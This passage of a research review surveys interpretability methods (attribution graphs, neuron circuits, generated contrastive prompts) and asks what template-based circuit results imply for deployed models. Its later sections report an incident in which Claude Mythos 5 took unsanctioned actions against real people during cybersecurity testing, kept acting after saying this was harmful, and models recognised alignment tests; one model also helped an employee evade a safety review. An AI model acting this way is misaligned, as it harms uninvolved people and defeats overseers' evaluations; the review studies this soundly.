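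However, each success is the best result from several combinations of features and strengths. Some combinations directly amplified features for the answer, so a successful swap does not always show that the model passed through the intermediate state. Birardi and Paulo also developed the method on the state-capital prompt and worried that it might fit that template too closely. Without adjustment, the method succeeded on 78% of swaps between fictional characters' authors, 42% between company founders and 19% between painters.

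*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. GPT-5 mini receives a short description of each feature, based on text that activates it, and groups the descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

One evaluation compared the automatic groups of features with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. Given a description of a group, a language model had to pick the one feature in ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, 67% for human groups and 22% for random groups. This test favours the automatic method, which forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions. When the language model instead had to identify passages that activated the features, it scored 82% for both automatic and human groups. Both tests measure whether a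 group is coherent, not whether it correctly explains the answer of the model being studied.

The method found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying it raised the probability. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier researchers had found.

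Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A language model selected ten for human review, and the researchers considered two of them interesting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that Gemma had planned ahead, but the graph alone cannot rule out that it simply associates "North Fork" with rivers. They did, however, find the example without writing a template or a contrasting prompt.

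Researchers can also compare graphs without reading them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to detect faulty reasoning steps from the structure of their attribution graphs. The signs of an error differ between kinds of task, so a classifier trained on one kind may not work on another.

### Sparse feature circuits, with and without pairs

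Marks and colleagues traced circuits of features before attribution graphs existed, using sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. Their method works with or without paired prompts. For subject–verb agreement, they used pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent" to estimate the effect of patching each feature.

Ordinary text has no corrupted version, so they compared each feature's activation with zero and measured the feature's effect on the probability of the actual next token. They also needed groups of similar examples to average over, which a template would normally supply. To get these, they automatically clustered passages from the Pile by how the model processed them, then found a circuit for each cluster. One cluster contained passages that continue a numbered sequence. Clustering removes the need to write a template, but a person still has to work out what the passages in a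 cluster have in common, which may not be a single behaviour.

### The case for ordinary neurons

Transcoders would be unnecessary if researchers could trace the model's own neurons, and some now argue that they can. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on the agreement sentences that Marks and colleagues had used. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's output, which already mixes the contributions of all the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used individual neuron activations instead, circuits in Llama-3.1-8B were about 100 times smaller.

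They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as linear for the prompt under study and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features. Neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers compared activations with zero instead of using corrupted prompts. This test removed only part of the dependence on pairs, because the sentences still came from templates and the score was still the difference between the singular and plural verbs.

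Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas question in Llama. They found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's answer. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

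*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) found that disabling the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Another model used these to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. It is fairly easy to tell a passage about Colorado, for example, from random text, so a description that passes this test might still miss finer distinctions.

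In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store several in each. Cammarata thinks most apparent cases are neurons with one main job that has spread to related ones, such as a neuron for the letters "iy" that came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting their positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the definition of a job and on how many weak activations are included.

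These results conflict with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that transcoders were clearly better than neurons on every measure of interpretability and graph quality they used. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison dropped weakly active neurons and did not trace neurons with gradients. The two groups also studied different models, and newer architectures may have more readable neurons. The evidence is now strong enough that anyone who proposes a new transcoder should compare it with neurons traced in the same way.

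Using neurons instead of transcoder features would remove the reconstruction error and the risk that the replacement model computes its answer differently from the original. It would not explain attention, and tracing neurons on one prompt would still not show which property of the prompt mattered.

### Descriptions that hold for every prompt

The weight of 1.5 between "Dallas" and "Texas" in the earlier example depends only on the two features' vectors, so it is the same on every prompt. In principle, researchers could read such weights and describe a mechanism for all inputs without choosing prompts.

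Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features that were active on prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 fed into features for sums that end in 5. But the researchers had chosen the features using 10,000 prompts from one template.

When the analysis isn't restricted to a single prompt, many of the largest weights connect unrelated features. A model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their vectors overlap. Researchers call the resulting connections interference weights if they have no effect on the model's behaviour or make it worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding them was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt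 includes only features that are active together, so it leaves out most of these connections.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), another Anthropic paper, examines interference weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million weights when written out as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

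The paper measures each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the model's loss. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful.

Even then, tens of millions of weights remained in a very small model. In a random sample, 47.6% of all weights had a positive average helpfulness, so removing every harmful or useless weight would still leave far too many to read. Many of these help only slightly. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still more than twice as many weights as the original model has parameters. They suspect that a readable description would need different units from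 the tokens and transcoder features they used.

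## Generating contrasting prompts automatically

Single-prompt methods reduce the need for a second prompt, but a researcher still had to write one about Oakland for the most convincing test of the Dallas graph. If a program could write a contrasting prompt for any text, researchers could patch on ordinary prompts as well as on templates.

A generated pair has to meet four conditions:

1. The edit changes the factor under study and little else.
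2. The model's output changes.
3. Both prompts read like text the model might normally process.
4. Positions in one prompt correspond to positions in the other.

An edit that meets one condition can violate another. A model would probably complete "She left her umbrella at home, so when it started raining she got" with "wet". Suppose a researcher wants to know how the model uses the missing umbrella. Replacing "left her umbrella at home" with "had her umbrella in hand" keeps the number of words the same, but "wet" is still a likely word after "got", so the output may not change. Changing "got" to "stayed" as well makes "dry" the natural answer. But "stayed" favours "dry" with or without an umbrella, so the two prompts now differ in two factors.

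Ending both prompts with "she was" solves this, since one then leads to "soaked" and the other to "prepared". The pair now meets all four conditions, but only because the researcher rewrote the original sentence to suit the experiment. Doing the same for many sentences would amount to writing a template.

A program can check the second condition by running the model, and part of the fourth by counting tokens. The first and third require judgement, and automatic methods differ mainly in where that judgement comes from.

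### Filling templates from datasets

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Seth, Gosalia and colleagues describe how CircuitKIT turns a table of data into prompt pairs. The user writes one template for the clean prompt and one for the corrupted prompt, with slots named after the table's columns, and the program fills them row by row. By default, it then discards every pair whose prompts differ in length, but it can instead pad the corrupted prompt with neutral tokens or skip the alignment step.

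For Hugging Face datasets, CircuitKIT can also guess which columns hold the questions and answers. Before any search, it grades the resulting pairs green, yellow or red. It checks, among other things, whether the two prompts have the same number of tokens, the answer is a single token, the model usually answers correctly and the logit difference is large enough. These checks mostly cover the second and fourth conditions. A separate, optional check measures how much an edit changes a prompt's meaning, but a small change can still involve two factors.

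If the data contain no contrasting prompts, CircuitKIT can make them with fixed rules. One rule replaces a named person or place with another of the same type, one replaces a word with another of the same part of speech, and one swaps the subject and object of a sentence. Seth and colleagues warn that these rules may have nothing to change in safety-related prompts or prompts for instruction-tuned models, and recommend that users supply their own contrasts in those cases.

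The toolkit supports circuit discovery on 15 of its 16 ready-made tasks. The exception is IFEval, which tests instruction following. Seth and colleagues explain that compliance "has no natural contrastive pair". More data would not help, because swapping one instruction for another, as in the polite and rude summaries, leaves an instruction in both prompts.

Seth and colleagues tested the custom-data route on 334 rows of harmful and benign requests with yes-or-no answers. The length filter kept 265 pairs. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between refusing and complying when they gave everything outside it its value from the benign request. When they set everything outside it to zero, the model leaned towards complying with harmful requests. Two requests of equal length may still not match word for word, and they may differ in subject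 as well as in harmfulness.

They also tested whether the circuit kept its score when the prompts changed. Paraphrasing lowered the score by 0.00, and swapping subject and object lowered it by 0.05. But the test would also show a drop of 0.00 if the paraphrasing rule had left the prompts unchanged. The program rejected every variant that changed the length, so the test excluded many of the rewordings that would have been most informative.

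### Edits written by a language model

A language model can edit a sentence without a list of slots. The best evidence on how well this works comes from studies of self-explanation, in which a model must edit an input so that its own answer changes.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease using two to four facts. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of facts, so they knew the smallest edit to the facts that would change its answer. When they asked the models for any edit that would change the prediction, 97% of the edits on the income task worked. When they asked for the smallest such edit, only 36% did. Across all tasks, the models found an exact smallest edit 3% of the time when asked for any edit and 15% of the time when asked for the smallest.

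Models overshot when they were not asked to keep the edit small. To raise a predicted house price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with the maximum floor area and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When asked for a small edit, models often made changes too small to alter the prediction. Inconsistent predictions do not explain these failures. For Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, 91% of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

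Overshoot is a problem for patching only when it changes more factors than necessary. Changing four facts about a house at once breaks the first condition, because a patch could then restore any of them. Changing only the floor area, even by far more than necessary, doesn't break it. A large change may even help, because the smallest edit that changes an answer leaves both prompts close to the point where the model is undecided, and small errors then distort the recovery score. In an invented example with a clean logit difference of 0.2 and a corrupted one of −0.1, an error of 0.1 in the patched run shifts the score by about 0.33 on a scale from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean).

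In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama and Qwen models edit ordinary text. The models edited film reviews to reverse the sentiment, and short passages to change whether a given statement followed from them. The share of edits that changed the model's own answer ranged from 3% for the smallest Llama to about 96% for several larger models. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points.

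Edits can change the number of words in a prompt and so shift their positions, as an example from the instructions shows. One edit changes "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which reverses the sentiment but is three words shorter. In another version of the experiment, the model first lists the words responsible for its answer and may then change only those. This gives "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience", where each new word takes the position of the one it replaces and the rest stay in place.

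Restricting the edits this way usually kept them closer to the original but had a mixed effect on success. On film reviews, the success rate of the largest Qwen model fell from 94% to 83%, while Llama 8B's rose from 80% to 94%. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that the restricted edits agreed better with the words people had marked as important. They caution that this agreement may reflect the structure the instructions imposed and not what the model relies on.

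To create prompt pairs for patching, researchers can have a stronger model than the one they are studying propose several edits to a prompt. A program then keeps the edits that change the studied model's answer. Failed edits do little harm because the program discards them, but this filter also selects prompts whose answers are easy to change, just as a length filter selects prompts that are easy to align.

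### Editing real user prompts

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to real conversations. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from users. A language model looks for unexpected behaviour, and then an agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

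In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that adds its second argument to a random whole number smaller than its first. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the arguments "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

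This pair looks suitable for activation patching, although CHIVE doesn't do any patching itself. The new names probably have as many tokens as the old ones, and a researcher could score the model's choice between "9" and "11" where it states the range. Other edits would be harder to use. Removing a line of the system prompt stopped one model from helping an employee evade a safety review, but it also shifted the position of every later token.

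Agents can also write edits that change several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had language models screen the experiments for confounds, effects that would not recur and behaviour with no coherent cause. They wanted to exclude cases such as a story's heroine changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial rewording, where the edit changes the output but tests no recognisable factor. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so cost is no longer the main obstacle to producing contrasts for natural prompts.

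### Turning an internal change back into text

Another approach edits a text's internal representation and then works out what text would have produced the edited version. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, write this as

s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

Here enc turns a text s into a vector, f changes the vector, and enc⁻¹ is a trained model that turns a vector back into text. In the experiments, the texts were short biographies, and f changed the subject's gender without anyone having to list the words that convey it. One version of f transforms the vectors for men so that their mean and covariance match those for women, or the reverse.

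The alterations usually changed the perceived gender. People judged 86% of the biographies altered from male to female to be about women, compared with 10% of the originals. They judged 82% of those altered from female to male to be about men, compared with 3% of the originals.

Other details changed too. When a biography of Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer, was rewritten to be about "Ms. Wax", the years of selection for a professional list changed from 2017 and 2018 to 2016, and the new version added areas of practice, including family law. Avitan and colleagues say that the inversion step often changes numbers and places or paraphrases the text even without an intervention. Some changes reflect associations in the data, such as replacing "Dr." with "Ms" in biographies of doctors.

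Researchers could remove some of this noise by reconstructing the biography without an intervention and using that version as the clean prompt, so that both prompts have passed through the inversion step. The stereotyped additions would remain, because they are part of what the vector encodes about gender. The method is therefore better for discovering what a representation associates with a property than for isolating the property. The two prompts in a pair also rarely line up token by token.

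*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) deals with another source of unwanted change, random sampling. If researchers alter a model and sample a new text, some differences from the old text will be due to chance. The paper's method infers random values that could have led the original model to produce the old text and reuses them in the altered model. The old and new texts then form a minimal pair with respect to the intervention, though they may still differ in many words because one changed token can affect everything after it.

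### Contrasts found in data

Researchers can look for contrasting examples in an existing dataset instead of editing prompts. In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) ranked science questions by three measures of their value for training a Qwen model, including how steadily the model learns the right answer. They then used EAP-IG to find one circuit for the top-ranked questions and another for the bottom-ranked ones.

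This removes the need to write contrasts, but the two groups may also differ in subject, length and wording. To preserve length, Lee and colleagues corrupted each question by adding Gaussian noise to its token vectors instead of patching between the groups. The search therefore had the drawbacks of noise that Zhang and Nanda described.

To test the circuits, Lee and colleagues disabled them and recalculated each question's value. For the measure of steady learning, disabling the top-ranked group's circuit removed 99.98% of the gap between the groups, disabling the bottom-ranked group's circuit removed 98%, and disabling random edges removed 27%. Since disabling either circuit has nearly the same effect, both probably contain parts that the model needs to answer any of the questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two groups rely on different mechanisms.

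### Keeping the response fixed

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* could match positions in long answers because it ran the model on the same response under both prompts. It then compared the model's predictions at each token.

The researchers gave a Gemma 4 model and a DeepSeek reasoning model thousands of online posts about moral conflicts and asked whether each post's author was in the wrong. The contrasting prompt added a sentence in which the user suggested that the author was in the wrong. This lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and Gemma's from 76.2% to 72.6%. DeepSeek mentioned the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses and Gemma in only four, according to a keyword search with manual checks.

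To find where the suggestion had its effect, the researchers trained a small network to edit the residual stream at a middle layer. The edits had to make the predictions under one prompt match those under the other. They measured success as

recovery = 1 − L / D

where D is the average KL divergence between the predictions under the two prompts and L is the divergence that remains after the edits. For DeepSeek, recovery was 47.8%. Training the network to reproduce the other run's activations instead gave only 20.4%, so similar activations did not guarantee similar predictions.

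The trained network might produce the effect in a way that the model doesn't, so the researchers used it only to suggest where to patch. The network's most important edits were concentrated in the question and in filler such as line breaks and punctuation. Patching the model's own activations there gave the recoveries of 16% and 19% reported earlier. Filler alone accounted for 11.4% in Gemma, and the question alone accounted for 11.3% in DeepSeek.

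The posts are natural and varied, but every prompt places them in the same frame and the suggestion always has the same wording, so the contrast between prompts is still templated. The study's results may not hold for a suggestion that the post's author is in the right, or for one hidden inside the post.

### Agents that design their own experiments

An agent can combine these steps by proposing a hypothesis, writing prompts to test it and patching between them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues gave their Claude-based agent a list of a circuit's components and 20 prompts from the task. The agent could run activation patching, inspect attention and look up token positions. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component before describing the component's role.

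The agent moved away from the IOI template. To test whether a head depended on the sentence describing giving, it wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". To test whether the head needed human names, it wrote "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". A sensible variation like this second prompt can easily spoil the measurement. The natural next word is "the", not "client", so the usual logit difference between two names has no direct equivalent.

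Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot system, which gave the same model a fixed set of results and no way to run more experiments. The patching results in that set came from contrasting prompts drawn at random from the task's dataset. The two systems matched the published descriptions of components about equally well. However, the score covered only the final descriptions, so an agent that tested a description on varied prompts got no more credit than one that guessed it. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent's own prompts were useless.

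To test how much the agent relied on its memory of the published IOI circuit, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled values. Performance barely changed until shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Performance held up below that level either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern.

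As an alternative to comparing against published answers, Haklay and colleagues proposed swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's predictions change. The change should be small if the heads do the same job. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they scored how well different groupings of heads fitted these changes, on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's 0.03 on average, and random groups −0.28. This test assesses only the grouping of heads, not whether the agent's prompt pairs isolated the factor it meant to test.

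### When the generator acts as a template

Most of these methods still rely on some form of template. CircuitKIT's users write it themselves, and its length filter also restricts the structure of the pairs. The study of moral conflicts keeps the template in the frame and the inserted sentence. Instructions to a language model are less restrictive, but "change only the words responsible for the sentiment" still fixes the kind of edit. CHIVE comes closest to removing the template, because its agent chooses edits for each real prompt, but it studies only the model's behaviour, not its internals.

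Generating prompts automatically can be an improvement even if it only moves the template into the generator. A generator that varies the wording, subject and sentence structure tests a circuit in more ways than a frame with three slots does. The number of pairs is a poor measure of this variety. If a thousand generated pairs all replace one of twenty adjectives, the generator is in effect a template with a single slot.

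Researchers can use the transfer comparison from Rai and colleagues to test whether a circuit depends on the instructions used to generate its prompt pairs. They would write two independent sets of instructions for changing the same factor, such as one that substitutes words and one that rewrites the situation, and find a circuit on the pairs from each. Suppose the second circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 on its own pairs. If the first circuit scores 0.88 on those pairs, and scores vary by as much between fresh samples from one set of instructions, the result does not seem to depend on the instructions. If it scores 0.60, the first circuit probably reflects how its generator writes contrasts.

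The two generators should not share a length filter, because the comparison would then leave out the prompts that the filter removes. Language models can mark corresponding spans in pairs of unequal length, as they do when they write schemas, and researchers can then compare effects span by span. If the transfer score is low, researchers would also need to examine the pairs more closely, since one generator may have changed a second factor that the other did not.

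## What template results can say about deployed models

Suppose researchers use a few hundred templated requests to find a circuit that makes a model withhold dangerous information. The company that sells the model would like to conclude that it will also withhold such information from users. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The circuit is faithful on the template.
2. Users' prompts call on the same behaviour as the template does.
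3. When they do, the model produces the behaviour with the same mechanism.
4. Nothing else in a long conversation overrides the mechanism.

Researchers can test the first premise by patching in both directions on new prompts from the template, with more than one kind of replacement value. Patching can't test the second premise, which is about users. Researchers have to sample real conversations and check how often the behaviour occurs in them and in what form. For example, a user might spread a dangerous request over an hour in five harmless-looking steps, even if the template puts it in one sentence.

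To test the third premise, researchers have to intervene on the circuit while the model processes real prompts. They can't assume the result, since fewer than a third of the template pairs that Rai and colleagues compared transferred in both directions. Checking that the circuit's components are active isn't enough either. According to a post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, two features can both be active on a prompt when only one of them affects the output, because they feed into different later features.

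The fourth premise can fail even if the third holds. Suppose the circuit raises the logit of a refusal by 3 relative to that of a compliant answer, which is enough to make the model refuse on the template. If forty pages of earlier conversation shift the difference by 5 toward compliance, the model complies, although the circuit works as before. To test for this, researchers need full-length transcripts in which they can add or remove parts of the context.

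If each of the four premises is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 41%. If they are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Most circuit studies test only the first premise.

### Harmful framing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can use templates to study deployed models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues describe a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 129 two-choice questions. They asked each question twice, once alone and once after a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model answered every question correctly without the statement, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% with it.

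The researchers considered three explanations. The model might represent the wrong option as the true one, it might select the right option and then switch near the end, or something might stop it from selecting the right option at all. A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which counts against the first explanation. The attention heads that normally carry the right option forward no longer attended to it reliably, which counts against the second.

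The researchers traced the interference to a feature they call "refuse and redirect". On other text, this feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When it was in a head's query and harm-detection features were in a token's key, the head paid less attention to that token. The match between them was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" brought accuracy back up to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect.

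This is good evidence that the mechanism exists in a production model, because the intervention changed that model's answers. But the account is incomplete, because strengthening the harm-detection feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, while suppressing it on the right option did not consistently restore the answer. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

The 48.1% score is close to the 50% or so expected from random guessing, whereas a model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero. The average could include deliberate withholding on some questions, but it is also consistent with the researchers' finding that the two options often received similar amounts of attention. With only two options, a model whose choice is disrupted will often pick the wrong one, which can look like a decision to mislead.

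The second premise is doubtful here, since few users phrase a harmful request as a multiple-choice question. Goel and colleagues looked beyond the template for other features that interact with "refuse and redirect" in the same heads. One was active when users listed medical symptoms, to which the model typically responds by telling them to see a doctor. They found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. These examples suggest that the mechanism has wider uses, but they don't show how often it produces such answers.

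The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. The effect therefore depends on assistant training, which companies change from one release to the next, so researchers would have to check the mechanism again in each new model.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a circuit found in one format predicts how well a model does in another. They ran 13 base models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems such as "44 + 22 =" and on the same problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words.

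They made the corrupted prompts by swapping plus and minus, and discarded pairs that differed in length. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP unit contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem over its answer to the corrupted one. They used the model's own answers because the model was usually wrong in some formats. A measure based on the correct answer would have identified units that could produce that answer, even if the model wasn't using them.

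The top 1% of units on problems in digits made up the numeric circuit. De Varda and colleagues measured how far each problem in words engaged it:

loading(x) = Σ (score of unit u on problem x), summed over all units u in the numeric circuit

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeric circuit | Median correlation between loading and a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.38 |
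| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.29 |

The overlap is the Jaccard index between the top 1% of units in each format. Two random selections would score about 0.005, while a score of 0.145 means that the two formats share about a quarter of their top units. Models whose circuits overlapped more tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish. In Italian the correlation was 0.47 and not statistically significant.

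Models almost always failed on problems that barely engaged the numeric circuit. They did better on problems that engaged it strongly, but still often failed. Engaging the circuit therefore looks necessary for a right answer but not sufficient. The English problems test this best, because models got so few Italian problems right that almost any group of them would have an accuracy near zero.

With such a result, the developer of a deployed model could flag answers that the model produced without engaging the circuit, but couldn't trust the rest. Entropy, a simpler signal that measures the model's uncertainty in its next-token prediction, may work as well or better. In Llama-3.1-8B, loading explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, and entropy explained 11.9%. In Spanish, loading explained 5.3% and entropy explained 20.4%. But loading added information that entropy lacked,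 and it matched or beat classifiers trained on the model's activations.

The method works only if researchers find the circuit on problems the model can solve. It can show that two formats engage the same units, but the units may carry out a different computation in each. All four formats are also templates, and none of the problems resembles a message from a user who wants help splitting a bill.

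### Replaying a real incident

Evidence on the fourth premise has to come from long contexts, and an incident in July 2026 provides an example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' cybersecurity skills when some of them acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

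In the most serious run, Mythos 5 treated a real person as a simulated part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested what information would have changed what it did. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers generated such a summary at the point just before a key action, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the response to every action the model attempted, so the replays could not affect anyone. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model direct questions about the person and the limits of the task.

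The original and edited summaries work much like a clean and a corrupted prompt, except that no template produced them. The researchers changed the text rather than the activations, so their results show which information mattered but not which parts of the model used it. Patching between two replays would be difficult because the edits change the length of the summary.

The experiment used random combinations of 16 edits that added evidence that the person was real and outside the test. With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But its conduct did not change, and even with all 16 edits it continued in every sample.

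A section with an explicit instruction not to proceed had a much larger effect than evidence from which the model could have inferred that it shouldn't. The model still continued in 3 of 25 samples, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning.

Mythos 5's answers differed from its actions, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on templates. A direct question about whether an action is harmful suits a template because it is short and has a yes-or-no answer. A researcher who studied only such questions might have found a faithful circuit for judging harm and concluded that the model would act on its judgement. But six of the seven models in this experiment often continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm someone. The result depends partly on the wording, since only three showed a clear gap between their answers and actions when the question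 was whether the person was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also describe the model's conduct as a form of motivated reasoning, because its invalid arguments always favoured continuing. They regard their evidence about the causes as indirect because they didn't have details of how Anthropic trained the model.

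A single transcript is realistic, unlike a template, but it covers only one context. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also ran eight models through 100 varied simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious kind of action in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or less.

These rates may not carry over to real use, because a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with users. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. The newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that they might be in an alignment test, so their better conduct may reflect either better alignment or better recognition of tests.

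### Four kinds of claim

Template results support the claim that a mechanism exists better than they support any other kind of claim. One well-designed experiment can be enough, because if an intervention changes a model's output as predicted, the model contains something that works that way on at least some prompts. The experiment has to use the deployed model itself, as was done with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and not a smaller model from the same family.

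Claims about where a mechanism lies are less secure, because they depend on how researchers carry out the search. Mahale examined what this would mean for regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system", and it gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale wrote a program that turned each circuit from the seven-choice IOI experiment into a short statement for such a document. The statement gave the circuit's size class and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The flip rate is the chance that two analyses produce different statements:

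F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of analyses and n_c the number that produce statement c. If six of ten analyses pointed to early layers and four to late ones, F would be 1 − (30 + 12) / 90, or 0.53.

In the experiment, 73.2% of pairs of analyses disagreed, and 59.4% would still disagree if every analyst had to use the same metric. The most common statement, which described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of analyses. The next most common, which described a small circuit mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale's loosest standard for filing such evidence would require one statement to come from at least 80% of analyses.

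When Mahale ignored size in the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore do better than random selection, but their results are not consistent enough for an audit.

However, these statements leave out what the circuit does. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit begins with heads in early layers and ends with name movers in late ones, so "early" and "late" can each correctly describe part of the same circuit. Also, more than half of the 15,840 planned analyses produced no circuit that met the selection rule. Mahale studied one small model and one task, and makes no claim about larger models. The results still give a regulator good reason to ask for more than a circuit's location, such as the result of disabling the circuit on cases the provider did not choose.

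Predictions about new inputs need all four premises, so templates alone support them only weakly. The arithmetic study comes closest to supporting them, and its circuit mostly predicted the model's failures. Researchers can make such predictions more convincing by writing them down before running the model on a sample of real prompts. They should also compare them with a forecast based on the model's past answers. If the circuit adds nothing to that forecast, it may still explain the behaviour but doesn't help predict it.

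Results from templated prompts provide almost no evidence that a model lacks a harmful mechanism. If 1,000 random prompts from a template show no sign of a behaviour, its rate on that template is probably below about 0.3%, but this sets no limit on its rate for other prompts. Generating more prompts from the template won't reveal a mechanism that needs a trigger the template can't produce. Patching would also miss a harmful mechanism that works the same way on the clean and corrupted prompts.

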